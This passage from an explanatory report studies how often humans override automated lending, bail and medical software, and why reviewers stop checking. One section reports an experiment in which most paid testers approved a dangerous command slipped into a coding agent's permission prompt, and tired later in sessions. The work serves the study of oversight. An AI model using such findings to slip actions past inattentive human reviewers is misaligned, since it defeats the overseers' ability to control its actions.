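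A low override rate may therefore mean only that a lender sends its difficult cases through a channel that the count excludes. It may also mean that the lender's model is good, or that the reviewers do not check it. The rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, the careful principal and the careless one both overruled 1.8 percent of proposals.

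Override rates also leave out people who never apply. Bhutta and colleagues compared the number of mortgage applications in mid-2020 with the number of credit checks that lenders ran on people who already had a mortgage. People with low credit scores were much less likely to go from a credit check to a formal application, probably because lenders discouraged them. An underwriter might have approved some of these people against the software's advice.

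### Overrides in 2018 and 2019

The researchers started with 14.9 million mortgage applications to buy or refinance a home, having already excluded those that applicants withdrew or never completed. They removed applications to small lenders, applications for unusual types of loan or loans too large for the government-backed programmes, and applications with missing data, which left 9.76 million. Finally, they dropped about 785,000 applications that had no recommendation from any of the three main automated underwriting systems (AUS). These are Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU), Freddie Mac's successor to Loan Prospector, and a scorecard from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA).

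The study treats anything short of a full approval as an AUS rejection. This includes referrals to a person, as well as loans that pass on risk but break one of the buyer's rules. The lenders' decisions on the remaining applications were as follows:

| | AUS accepted | AUS rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,372,025 | 572,131 | 8,944,156 |
| Lender refused | 6.9% (about 578,000) | 60.4% (about 346,000) | 10.3% (about 923,000) |
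| Lender approved | 93.1% (about 7,794,000) | 39.6% (about 227,000) | 89.7% (about 8,021,000) |

Underwriters refused 578,000 applicants whom the AUS had accepted (high-side overrides) and approved 227,000 whom it had rejected (low-side overrides). Together, these overrides make up 9 percent of all applications. Bhutta and colleagues reported nearly identical counts in their 2021 draft.

Lenders overrode 39.6 percent of automated rejections, but these 227,000 approvals were only 2.5 percent of all applications. The systems are designed to refer doubtful cases to people, so the high override rate among rejections does not mean that underwriters distrust the software.

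Because the AUS rejected so few applicants, refusals still made up 72 percent of all overrides. If lenders had followed every recommendation, they would have refused about 572,000 people. They refused 923,000, or 61 percent more. Overrides helped some applicants, but on balance they made lending stricter.

The researchers dropped 785,000 applications, almost as many as there were overrides. A few went through other software, but most seem to have had no automated recommendation. Lenders were very likely to refuse them. If people decided all of these cases, the share of applications whose outcome did not simply follow one of the three systems would be about 16 percent instead of 9 percent.

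### Departures that were not free judgments

An underwriter can refuse an applicant whom the AUS accepted without disagreeing with the AUS's rules. Suppose a borrower reports an income of $8,000 a month and would pay $3,600 a month on her debts, or 45 percent of her income. DU approves the loan. Her employer then confirms an income of only $6,000, which raises the ratio to 60 percent, above Fannie Mae's limit of 50 percent. If the underwriter refuses her without resubmitting the application, the refusal counts as a high-side override, even though he only corrected the data and DU would also have rejected the loan with the correct income.

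Lenders must report a reason for every refusal, and two of the standard reasons are unverified information and an incomplete application. In a study of differences between racial groups, Bhutta and colleagues found that these two reasons accounted for a substantial share of the extra refusals of minority applicants that credit scores, debts and other recorded facts did not explain. This suggests that failed checks are common, but it does not show what share of the 578,000 high-side overrides they caused.

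Other refusals come from overlays, the stricter rules that lenders add to a loan programme's own requirements. An underwriter applying an overlay has no more discretion than one following Desktop Underwriter (DU). A lender may adopt overlays even when a government-backed programme covers the risk of default, because it fears that the programme will sue it or make it buy back a bad loan.

To see how much lenders' standards differ, Bhutta and colleagues estimated how likely each of the 100 largest lenders was to refuse a White applicant with given finances and a given AUS result. They used only White applicants so that racial bias would not distort the measure. The strictest third of lenders were about 13 percentage points more likely to refuse such an applicant than the most lenient third, a large difference given that lenders refused only 8 percent of White applicants overall.

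White applicants at the strict lenders had an average credit score of 718, against 712 at the lenient lenders, and asked to borrow a smaller share of the home's value, so weaker applicants alone do not explain the strictness. The lenders that were strict with White applicants were also strict with Black applicants, and those that were strict overall were also strict with people on low incomes and people with low credit scores. This consistency suggests that the strictness came more from company policy than from the opinions of individual underwriters. The policies may not have been written rules, because a lender could get the same result by hiring cautious underwriters or checking documents more thoroughly.

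Low-side overrides often follow rules too. An underwriter who approves a referred loan under Fannie Mae's manual underwriting guidelines is still following Fannie Mae's rules, although the manual guidelines leave him more to decide. In other cases, the AUS rated the risk acceptable but the loan broke a programme's rules. A lender that approves such a loan and keeps it instead of selling it has not disputed the software's assessment of the borrower.

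The statistical results fit this account. The applicant's recorded finances, race and location, together with the lender's identity, account for 57 percent of the variation in lenders' decisions on applications that the AUS rejected, but only 24 percent on those it accepted. High-side overrides therefore seem to depend more on facts missing from the data, such as a low appraisal. Part of the gap, however, arises because the AUS rejected fewer applications than it accepted, and a long list of variables fits a small group of cases more closely than a large one.

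Lenders have more freedom with loans they keep than with loans they sell, but they still ran 77 percent of the kept loans through an AUS. Of the kept loans that a government-backed programme would have covered, roughly 90 percent had a positive recommendation, compared with 97 percent of approved applications in the main sample. The lower share may mean that lenders use their own judgment more when they bear the risk themselves, as the incentives created by loan buyers would suggest. Or lenders may have to keep some loans because nobody will buy a loan approved against the software's advice.

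Underwriters therefore overturned the recommendation on their own judgment of the case in less than 9 percent of these applications. The figures do not allow an estimate of how much less.

### Why bank supervisors wanted fewer overrides

Bank regulators gave underwriters another reason to agree with the software by discouraging overrides. In a May 1997 bulletin, the OCC (1997) listed "excessive overrides" among the improper uses of scoring models that its examiners had found. It extended the bulletin to federal savings associations in November 2015.

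The appendix to the bulletin told banks to set a maximum override rate and to track every override by reason. Banks that could not show that their overrides worked were to phase them out as soon as possible. The OCC noted that the manual supplied with a purchased model prescribes a reasonable level of overrides, so the vendor also advised banks on how often to override its model.

The OCC accepted that some overrides are reasonable, and that a reasonable rate depends on the product and on whether the bank uses the score as one input or as the decision itself. It also wanted banks to watch their override rates for signs that a model lacked an important factor. For example, if underwriters keep overriding the model to approve people with large deposits at the bank, and those people repay, the bank can add deposits to the model. The underwriters' knowledge then improves the model, and the bank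 needs fewer overrides.

Fair-lending law gave the OCC a second reason for its limits on overrides. If a bank decides only by score, applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so treating them differently is not unequal treatment in law. If staff can override the score, examiners can compare individual cases. Suppose a White applicant and a Black applicant both score 195 where the cutoff is 200. A bank without overrides refuses both. If an underwriter accepts the White applicant after hearing about an illness, the bank may have to explain why nobody asked the Black applicant about her late payments.

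For this reason, the OCC told its examiners to focus particularly on overrides. Wayne Rushton, a senior OCC official, said in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* that frequent overrides could lead a bank to apply its standards unevenly. He did not object to banks using overrides to expand one kind of lending, as long as they used them fairly.

The mortgage data show why supervisors look at overrides. Lenders' decisions differed from the AUS recommendation for 15 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White applicants. Among applicants the AUS had accepted, lenders refused Black applicants 5 percentage points more often than White applicants. The gap fell to 1.8 points after the researchers adjusted for the lender and for recorded differences in finances and location. In the version published in 2025, Bhutta and colleagues conclude that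 risks missing from their data explain at least part of the remaining gap, and that unequal treatment plays a smaller role than earlier research suggested.

Bankers also believed in a limit on overrides that the OCC had not published. A reader of the newsletter Compliance Action (1999) asked whether examiners would look for discrimination at any lender that overrode more than 10 percent of its scores. The newsletter replied that examiners, at least at the OCC, were said to be using this guideline, though it was not in their written procedures. It advised lenders to begin their own audit when overrides reached 5 percent or even less, and to look for a loan officer who "believes that he or she knows better than the system".

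This is hearsay about an unwritten rule, and the newsletter gave no denominator for the 10 percent. The denominator matters because the mortgage lenders of 2018 and 2019 would have met the supposed limit with their overall rate of 9 percent, but their low-side rate under the OCC's formula was almost four times that limit. Still, a manager who believed in the guideline had a reason to keep overrides well below it, whether or not the overrides were good decisions.

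In its 2007 manual, the FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cutoff. It adds that overrides can seriously compromise the tests that banks run on their models. For example, a model may predict that 20 percent of applicants below the cutoff would default. Staff approve 20 of these applicants after hearing convincing explanations, and only one defaults, a rate of 5 percent. The bank might conclude that the model is too harsh and lower its cutoff for everyone, even though those 20 applicants were not typical of low-scoring applicants. To avoid this error, the bank has to analyse overrides separately.

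Both agencies worried about too many overrides, but a bank in which nobody ever overrode the score would have complied with any maximum. Neither the OCC's bulletin nor the FDIC's chapter sets a minimum rate or warns that a very low one might mean staff have stopped checking. The OCC did say that a bank relying on the score alone must take particular care to test it regularly, but that is a check on the model rather than on the people who review its results.

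A low override rate at a bank may therefore reflect its supervisors' wishes as much as competition or a loss of skill. Nonbank mortgage companies offer a rough comparison because they arguably face less scrutiny. Banks and credit unions refused 4.9 percent of applications for ordinary home-purchase loans, and nonbank companies refused 5.3 percent. For FHA loans, the figures were 9.8 and 10.1 percent. Bank supervision does not seem to have affected refusals much in this market. The test is weak, however, because these rates combine overrides with refusals that the AUS recommended, and fair-lending law applies to both groups.

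### A level without a trend

These figures give the override rate for two years, but they do not show whether it had fallen or stayed about the same. Lenders began to report AUS results nationally with their 2018 data, so these reports do not cover the 1990s and 2000s, when software took over most mortgage underwriting. In car lending, Khoei found that the share of loans underwritten by software hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, but that share does not measure how often people disagree with a recommendation.

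More than twenty years after Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, lenders still refused about one in 14 of the applicants whom an automated underwriting system (AUS) accepted. That rate is enough to reject the strongest claim, that competition had already stopped lenders from using their right to override. It is weaker evidence that individual underwriters had kept real authority, because many of the refusals came from company rules or failed checks.

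Later reports could show a trend, but simply comparing yearly override rates would be misleading, because the overall rate also depends on how many applications the AUS rejects. In 2018 and 2019 it rejected 6.4 percent. If it had rejected only 3 percent, and lenders had still overridden 6.9 percent of acceptances and 39.6 percent of rejections, the overall rate would have fallen from 9 percent to 7.9 percent without any underwriter becoming more passive.

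The override rate also depends on the mix of loans. Lenders refused 6.6 percent of applications to buy a home, 13.9 percent of ordinary refinancing applications and 19.8 percent of applications to refinance and take out cash. A refinancing boom like the one in 2020 could therefore change the override rate even if lenders treated each type of loan as before. Changes to the software can also affect the rate. In 2018 and 2019, DU's assessment did not include whether applicants had paid their rent on time, but Fannie Mae later added this. If an underwriter used to approve applicants because of their rent records and DU now approves them for the same reason, he will make fewer low-side overrides.

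The OCC, like the FDIC, accepted a temporarily high override rate while lenders' staff gained confidence in a new system. A later fall could mean that the confidence was justified, or that staff had stopped looking for mistakes. To tell which, a researcher would have to follow similar applications at the same lenders over several years, including cases where the software was wrong.

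## Whether human overrides improve lending decisions

An override rate measures how often people depart from the software's decisions, but not whether they were right to. To judge an override, a researcher has to compare its outcome with what would have happened without it, and a lender's records usually contain only one of the two. If an underwriter refuses an applicant the software would have approved, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers address this by running experiments or by estimating what the software's decision would have earned.

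### Replacing people, or giving them more discretion

The largest experiment took place at a US car lender that charged borrowers about 19 percent interest on average. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application to a human underwriter or to software that made the whole decision. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2024), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the software's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and defaulted 6.8 percent less often.

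The underwriters' loans earned 26.4 percent of the money invested. The loans chosen by the software, which was only an equation fitted to past loans, earned 2.7 percentage points more. Their default rate was also 1.6 points lower than the underwriters' rate of about 23.5 percent. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to predict part of the profit. But Jansen and colleagues (2021) showed in an earlier presentation that the software's profit advantage was almost the same, at 2.5 points, among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

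Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. They bid against other lenders for each loan, and the lender paid them an average of about $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount based on how their loans performed (Indarte 2021, discussing *Rise of the Machines*). The lender also restricted loans above 125 percent of the car's value for risky borrowers. On a car worth $20,000, an underwriter could therefore make a more attractive offer for a loan of $24,900 than for one of $25,100. The underwriters' loans clustered just below the limit. There, the software's borrowers were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years, and its profit advantage grew to 27.9 percent.

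Underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but underwriters did worse than the software on risky and complex ones. Jansen and colleagues attribute this gap partly to people's limited capacity to weigh many facts at once. Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case incentives would explain this result too.

The experiment compares people working without the software with software working without people, so it does not test overrides. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) came closer to testing them in *Machine + Man*, a study of 428 firms that sold goods on credit. The firms subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. Many firms restricted how far their staff could depart from the recommended limit.

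On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it when they had private information about a customer. Over the next three months, the gap between recommended and actual credit grew 18 percent more at firms with the slider than at the others. The firms with the slider made many small cuts and used the money for fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total.

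Customers' promptness in paying and credit scores improved more at the firms with the slider. The whole gain came from customers that were private companies with neither public accounts nor social media pages. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk. Where suppliers competed hard for a customer, the firms with the slider took on worse risks but won larger increases in orders. That may have been a sensible exchange, because suppliers also want sales and the model was trained only to predict late payment.

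The study covers only three months. Both groups could already depart from the model to some extent, so the study measures the effect of giving people more discretion, not the effect of giving them any at all. Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from the credit that firms gave. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

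At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided applications from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers from other financial institutions and gave them the final decision.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the company returned to human judgment. Chinese regulators had capped its interest rate at 24 percent, so the AI could no longer make up for a borrower's risk by charging more. Competition had also become fiercer, and the company wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses. For these customers, it expected soft information to matter more, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data, such as the credibility of an explanation.

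The company kept the AI, which examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application, then makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

The officers used their authority freely. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and the AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of them. The officers were also more generous than the AI on every term:

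| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Length | 17 months | 25 months |

The company told the researchers that officers rarely refused an applicant whom the AI accepted. Almost all of these overrides were therefore approvals of applicants the AI had rejected, whereas most overrides of US mortgage software in 2018 and 2019 were refusals.

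The average loan earned CNY 13,153 under the officers' decisions, 9 percent more than the estimated CNY 12,109 under the AI's. But in about 43 percent of cases, the officer's intervention lowered the value of the loan. The worst interventions lost more than the best ones gained. Even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases, the results ranged from a loss of 23.6 percent of the amount lent to a gain of 11.4 percent.

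### What the AI would have earned

The AI's profit of CNY 12,109 is an estimate, because the officers made every final decision. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a loan for which the AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8 percent interest and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew CNY 100,000 and repaid it, and the company earned CNY 5,933. The researchers assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same schedule at the AI's rate. The company would then have earned CNY 3,491. They credit the officer with the difference of CNY 2,442, or 2.44 percent of the amount lent, which comes mainly from lending more.

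If the AI would have refused the applicant, the researchers assume the company would have lent the money to other people at the previous month's average rate. They still use the actual borrower's repayment record.

Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower would be equally likely to default whatever the size and terms of the loan. Suppose a shopkeeper could repay CNY 100,000, but an officer lends her CNY 200,000 and she defaults. The officer caused the default, yet the calculation assumes she would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan. The method therefore hides some of the officers' most expensive mistakes. It also ignores the benefit of the AI refusing someone who later defaults.

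The problem is less serious here than it would be at most lenders, because the company rarely loses the money it lends. Its collectors visit borrowers, may contact their relatives and business associates, and finally sue, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. Still, about 16 percent of the loans were at least 10 days late at some point. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without these loans and found that officers did well under mostly similar conditions. This analysis cannot show whether officers caused any defaults, because it excludes every loan that defaulted.

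Another reason for caution is that the officers' credit limits were on average 27 percent higher than the AI's but their profit was only 9 percent higher, so they earned less per yuan of approved credit. The higher profit is a good result only if the company doesn't have to ration the money it lends. The officers' true advantage could be well below CNY 1,044 a loan, or zero.

### Where judgment helped and where it hurt

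The same data give better evidence about when officers did well. An error in the estimated AI profit matters less when the researchers compare groups of loans, unless the error is larger in one group. The table converts their estimates into yuan per CNY 100,000 lent, and each figure compares loans with the feature to loans without it.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution (CNY) |
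|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +460 |
| Officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +440 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +219 |
| Officer noted the business's prospects | +215 |
| Officer approved the loan during the busiest hours | −233 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | −385 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −481 |
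| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −998 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1,465 |

The gains all come from soft information. Liu points out that they may be overstated, because the company may not keep data on rejected applicants. The data would then include an applicant who was approved because the officer found a story about family support convincing, but not one who was refused because the story was unconvincing.

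Software has the advantage when there are many recorded facts to weigh together, and people may have it when there are few. This would explain why the car lender's underwriters did worst on complex loans, while discretion helped suppliers most with obscure customers, about whom little is recorded. The Chinese officers fit this pattern. They did better when they learned something that was unavailable to the AI, and worse when a borrower had several loans, which the AI already had data on and could analyse.

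Chen and colleagues blame distrust of the AI for the poor results with such borrowers and in cases where officers repeatedly requested documents. One officer told them, "we have better judgement than the model". But these are indirect measures of distrust. An officer who asks for a bank statement again may suspect fraud, and the effect of such requests was no longer statistically significant once the researchers considered all the features together.

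The value of the officers' judgment changed with their incentives. In July 2024 the company began weighting the default rate of an officer's past loans equally with the number of approvals. The loss from lending to someone from the officer's own province fell from CNY 1,569 to CNY 306 per CNY 100,000, and the benefit of information about family support rose from CNY 204 to CNY 787. But the officers seem to have tired more easily. Approving a loan during the busiest hours cost nothing before the change and CNY 603 after it. The company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new policy may not explain everything.

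The instructions loan officers receive may also affect their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that in a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

Studies outside lending are less favourable to human discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large US city who decide, with advice from an algorithm, which defendants to release before trial. When a judge releases more defendants, more of them usually miss court or commit new crimes, so the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The judges' overrides raised the rate of this misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. Ninety percent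 of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by overriding it at random.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

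*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that began to test applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire applicants who scored poorly. Managers who did so more often, from similar pools of applicants, ended up with workers who left sooner. How long a worker stays is only one measure of a good hire, but these firms had reason to care about it because training was expensive.

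Average results like these come mostly from ordinary conditions. Khoei's evidence from car lending during the pandemic suggests that human judgment may be more useful in a crisis.

### Accuracy against control

An organisation might accept worse decisions on average so that it can still correct its software. Indarte asks how much managerial override is desirable at the car lender, even if automated decisions earn more.

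Overrides can work like insurance. Suppose they cost a lender *k* a year in worse ordinary decisions. Each year there is a chance *q* that the software fails badly and causes a loss *L*, of which reviewers would prevent a share *s*. Keeping the overrides then pays on average if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose overrides cost $2 million a year and the software has a 5 percent chance each year of a failure that would cost $100 million. Reviewers who would prevent half the loss are worth $2.5 million a year, while those who would prevent a tenth of it are worth $500,000. Whether overrides are worth their cost therefore depends on whether the reviewers would recognise a failure. A judge whose overrides are no better than random offers little protection, but a reviewer who does slightly worse than the software in normal times may still notice when it starts refusing everyone from one town.

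Accuracy is also measured against a particular goal, which may be incomplete. The suppliers who competed for customers made worse decisions about credit risk with the slider, but they gained sales that the model was not designed to account for. An organisation that lets software decide alone gives up any purpose it did not build into the software. This defence of overrides does not work for bail, because the law requires the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. An override that increases misconduct without releasing more people is therefore a mistake.

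Low-side overrides also show whether borrowers repay when the system would have refused them. A fully automated lender never learns this, so it can go on refusing reliable borrowers for years. The Chinese company now has repayment records for more than 11,000 borrowers whom its AI would have refused. But a lender could get such records more systematically by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

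The Chinese company could return to human decisions because other institutions had kept employing loan officers. If all of its competitors had automated too, it might have found nobody experienced to hire. This suggests that each lender that keeps human reviewers helps preserve a supply of skilled people for the others. But that lender pays the whole cost itself, so it has little reason to keep reviewers for the sake of this shared benefit.

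But bad overrides do harm. On average across the judges, for every 1,000 defendants released, 24 more miss court or are arrested again than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. The people affected did not agree to bear that harm so that society could keep control over software.

An override can also give control to the wrong person. The lender has less control than it would have with the software when an officer lends too cheaply to someone from his home province, or when an underwriter places a risky loan just under the limit to win a commission. Making reviewers answer to the public may not solve this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and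 the judges returned to their usual practice soon after the vote.

The case for human control is strongest when reviewers have information the software lacks and no private reason to misuse the override. Angelova and colleagues conclude from the differences between judges that no single policy on human oversight will suit everyone. An organisation could let its best reviewers override freely and require the others to get a second opinion. It would first have to measure reviewers' results over enough cases to tell skill from luck.

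Where most reviewers lack that skill, an organisation can stay able to change or withdraw the system without letting them overrule individual decisions. The car lender did this in its experiment, though the purpose was to test the software. It sent some applications to underwriters at random, which kept them in practice and let the lender see at any time whether they or the software did better. A lender investing $100 million a year could send 5 percent of its applications to people. If its underwriters trailed the software by the same 2.7 points, this would cost about $135,000 in lost profit, plus the underwriters' pay. This arrangement would not help an applicant like Marsh if the software wrongly refused her.

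Such an arrangement is hard to sustain because each good result for the software makes the underwriters look less necessary. Jansen and colleagues noted in a 2020 draft that, near the end of the experiment, the car lender's managers had become more confident in the software and were sending it a larger share of the loans.

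## Why reviewers stop overriding

Reviewers may stop overriding software even when their overrides would improve its decisions. They may trust the software too much, have too little time to check it, or expect more blame for wrongly overriding it than for wrongly agreeing with it. After years of relying on the software, they may be unable to judge a case without it. They may also never see evidence of its mistakes.

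### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. A new reviewer may check every recommendation carefully. Most turn out to be right, so she begins to check less and approves a wrong one with the rest. Aghion and Tirole's model shows that checking a reliable system less can be sensible. Checking less becomes automation bias when the reviewer misses mistakes that would have been worth the effort of finding.

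Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as running commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 people to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

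Real users may be more careful, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a mistake could not damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the prompts, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

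### Too many cases and too little time

Software lets an organisation handle more cases with the same staff. As caseloads grow, a reviewer may have too little time on each case to find a mistake. She then agrees with the software even if she distrusts it, because she cannot read enough of the file to justify a different decision. In management, the span of control is the number of workers one person can supervise effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply this idea to AI, asking how many agents one expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue.

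The most extreme figures come from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Its PXDX system compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and approves the payment if the two match on Cigna's list. If they do not match, a Cigna doctor can reject the claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal Cigna records reported by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

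At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a doctor needed five minutes to read each file, the 60,000 denials alone would take 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 33 doctors.

The figures come from Cigna's own records, but Cigna disputes how they have been interpreted. It called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed misunderstood how PXDX works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna also says PXDX pays providers quickly and gives medical directors time for more complex cases. A ProPublica reporter agreed in an OPB interview that PXDX approves some claims automatically, but said the reporting concerned the large number it denies.

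Patients who sued Cigna in 2023 allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors used the PXDX algorithm to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. A federal judge let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He rejected Cigna's argument that it was free to use an algorithm to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, because the insurance plans left that decision to a "medical director", according to Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge*. He also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated them. The court has not decided whether the patients' allegation is true, since a judge asks only whether a claim is plausible at this stage, as Courthouse News explains. The case was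 still open in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna built a process in which a doctor signed each denial but had no need to check it, which is different from doctors gradually losing the habit of checking.

Reviewers may also tire during a session. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

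### Unequal blame

An organisation may ask reviewers to justify every override but not every agreement. A reviewer can then blame the software if a decision she agreed with goes wrong, but if she overrode it, the file contains her name and her reasons.

Suppose a reviewer thinks the software is wrong with probability *p*. She expects blame *A* if she agrees with a wrong recommendation, and blame *O* if she overrides a correct one. Overriding reduces the blame she can expect only if

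*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, which means *p* > *O*/(*A* + *O*).

If a reviewer would get as much blame for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong recommendation, she overrides whenever she thinks the software is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, she overrides only when she is more than 80 percent sure the software is wrong, so she accepts a recommendation that she thinks is 70 percent likely to be wrong.

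Lenders' staff face incentives of this kind. Bank supervisors discouraged overrides, and when the software refers a mortgage to an underwriter who then approves it, the lender has to give Fannie Mae more guarantees. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, judges followed the algorithm more closely just before an election, possibly because they feared blame if someone they had released against its advice committed a crime. This evidence does not show how many good overrides the fear of blame prevents.

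Incentives can also encourage overrides, as they may have done at the Chinese small-business lender, which judged its loan officers partly by how many loans they approved.

### Loss of skill and staff

A reviewer who relies on software gets less practice at judging cases alone. As experienced colleagues leave, new ones may never learn to do it. Eventually, reviewers may fail to recognise a mistake even when they have plenty of time and no fear of blame. The loss of staff is easier to document than the loss of skill. For example, the car lenders moved little lending from software to people during the pandemic, which Khoei blames on a shortage of trained underwriters.

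The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards.

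The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other conditions also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Busier doctors may also have inspected each patient more quickly, in which case workload, not lost skill, would explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of the inspection.

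Two other results are reasons for caution. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, so part of the decline could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

With the AI switched on, doctors found growths in 25.3 percent of patients. This was also below the original rate, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another interpretation, that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials comparing detection with and without AI may exaggerate how much it helps.

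Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Because the Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

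| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the AI. After losing it, they did about as well as before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The AI had not improved their results, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

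A loss of practice is not always harmful. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, distinguishes automation bias from what it calls skill reallocation. Automation bias is a failure of judgment in a particular case. In skill reallocation, people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on other tasks. A doctor might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

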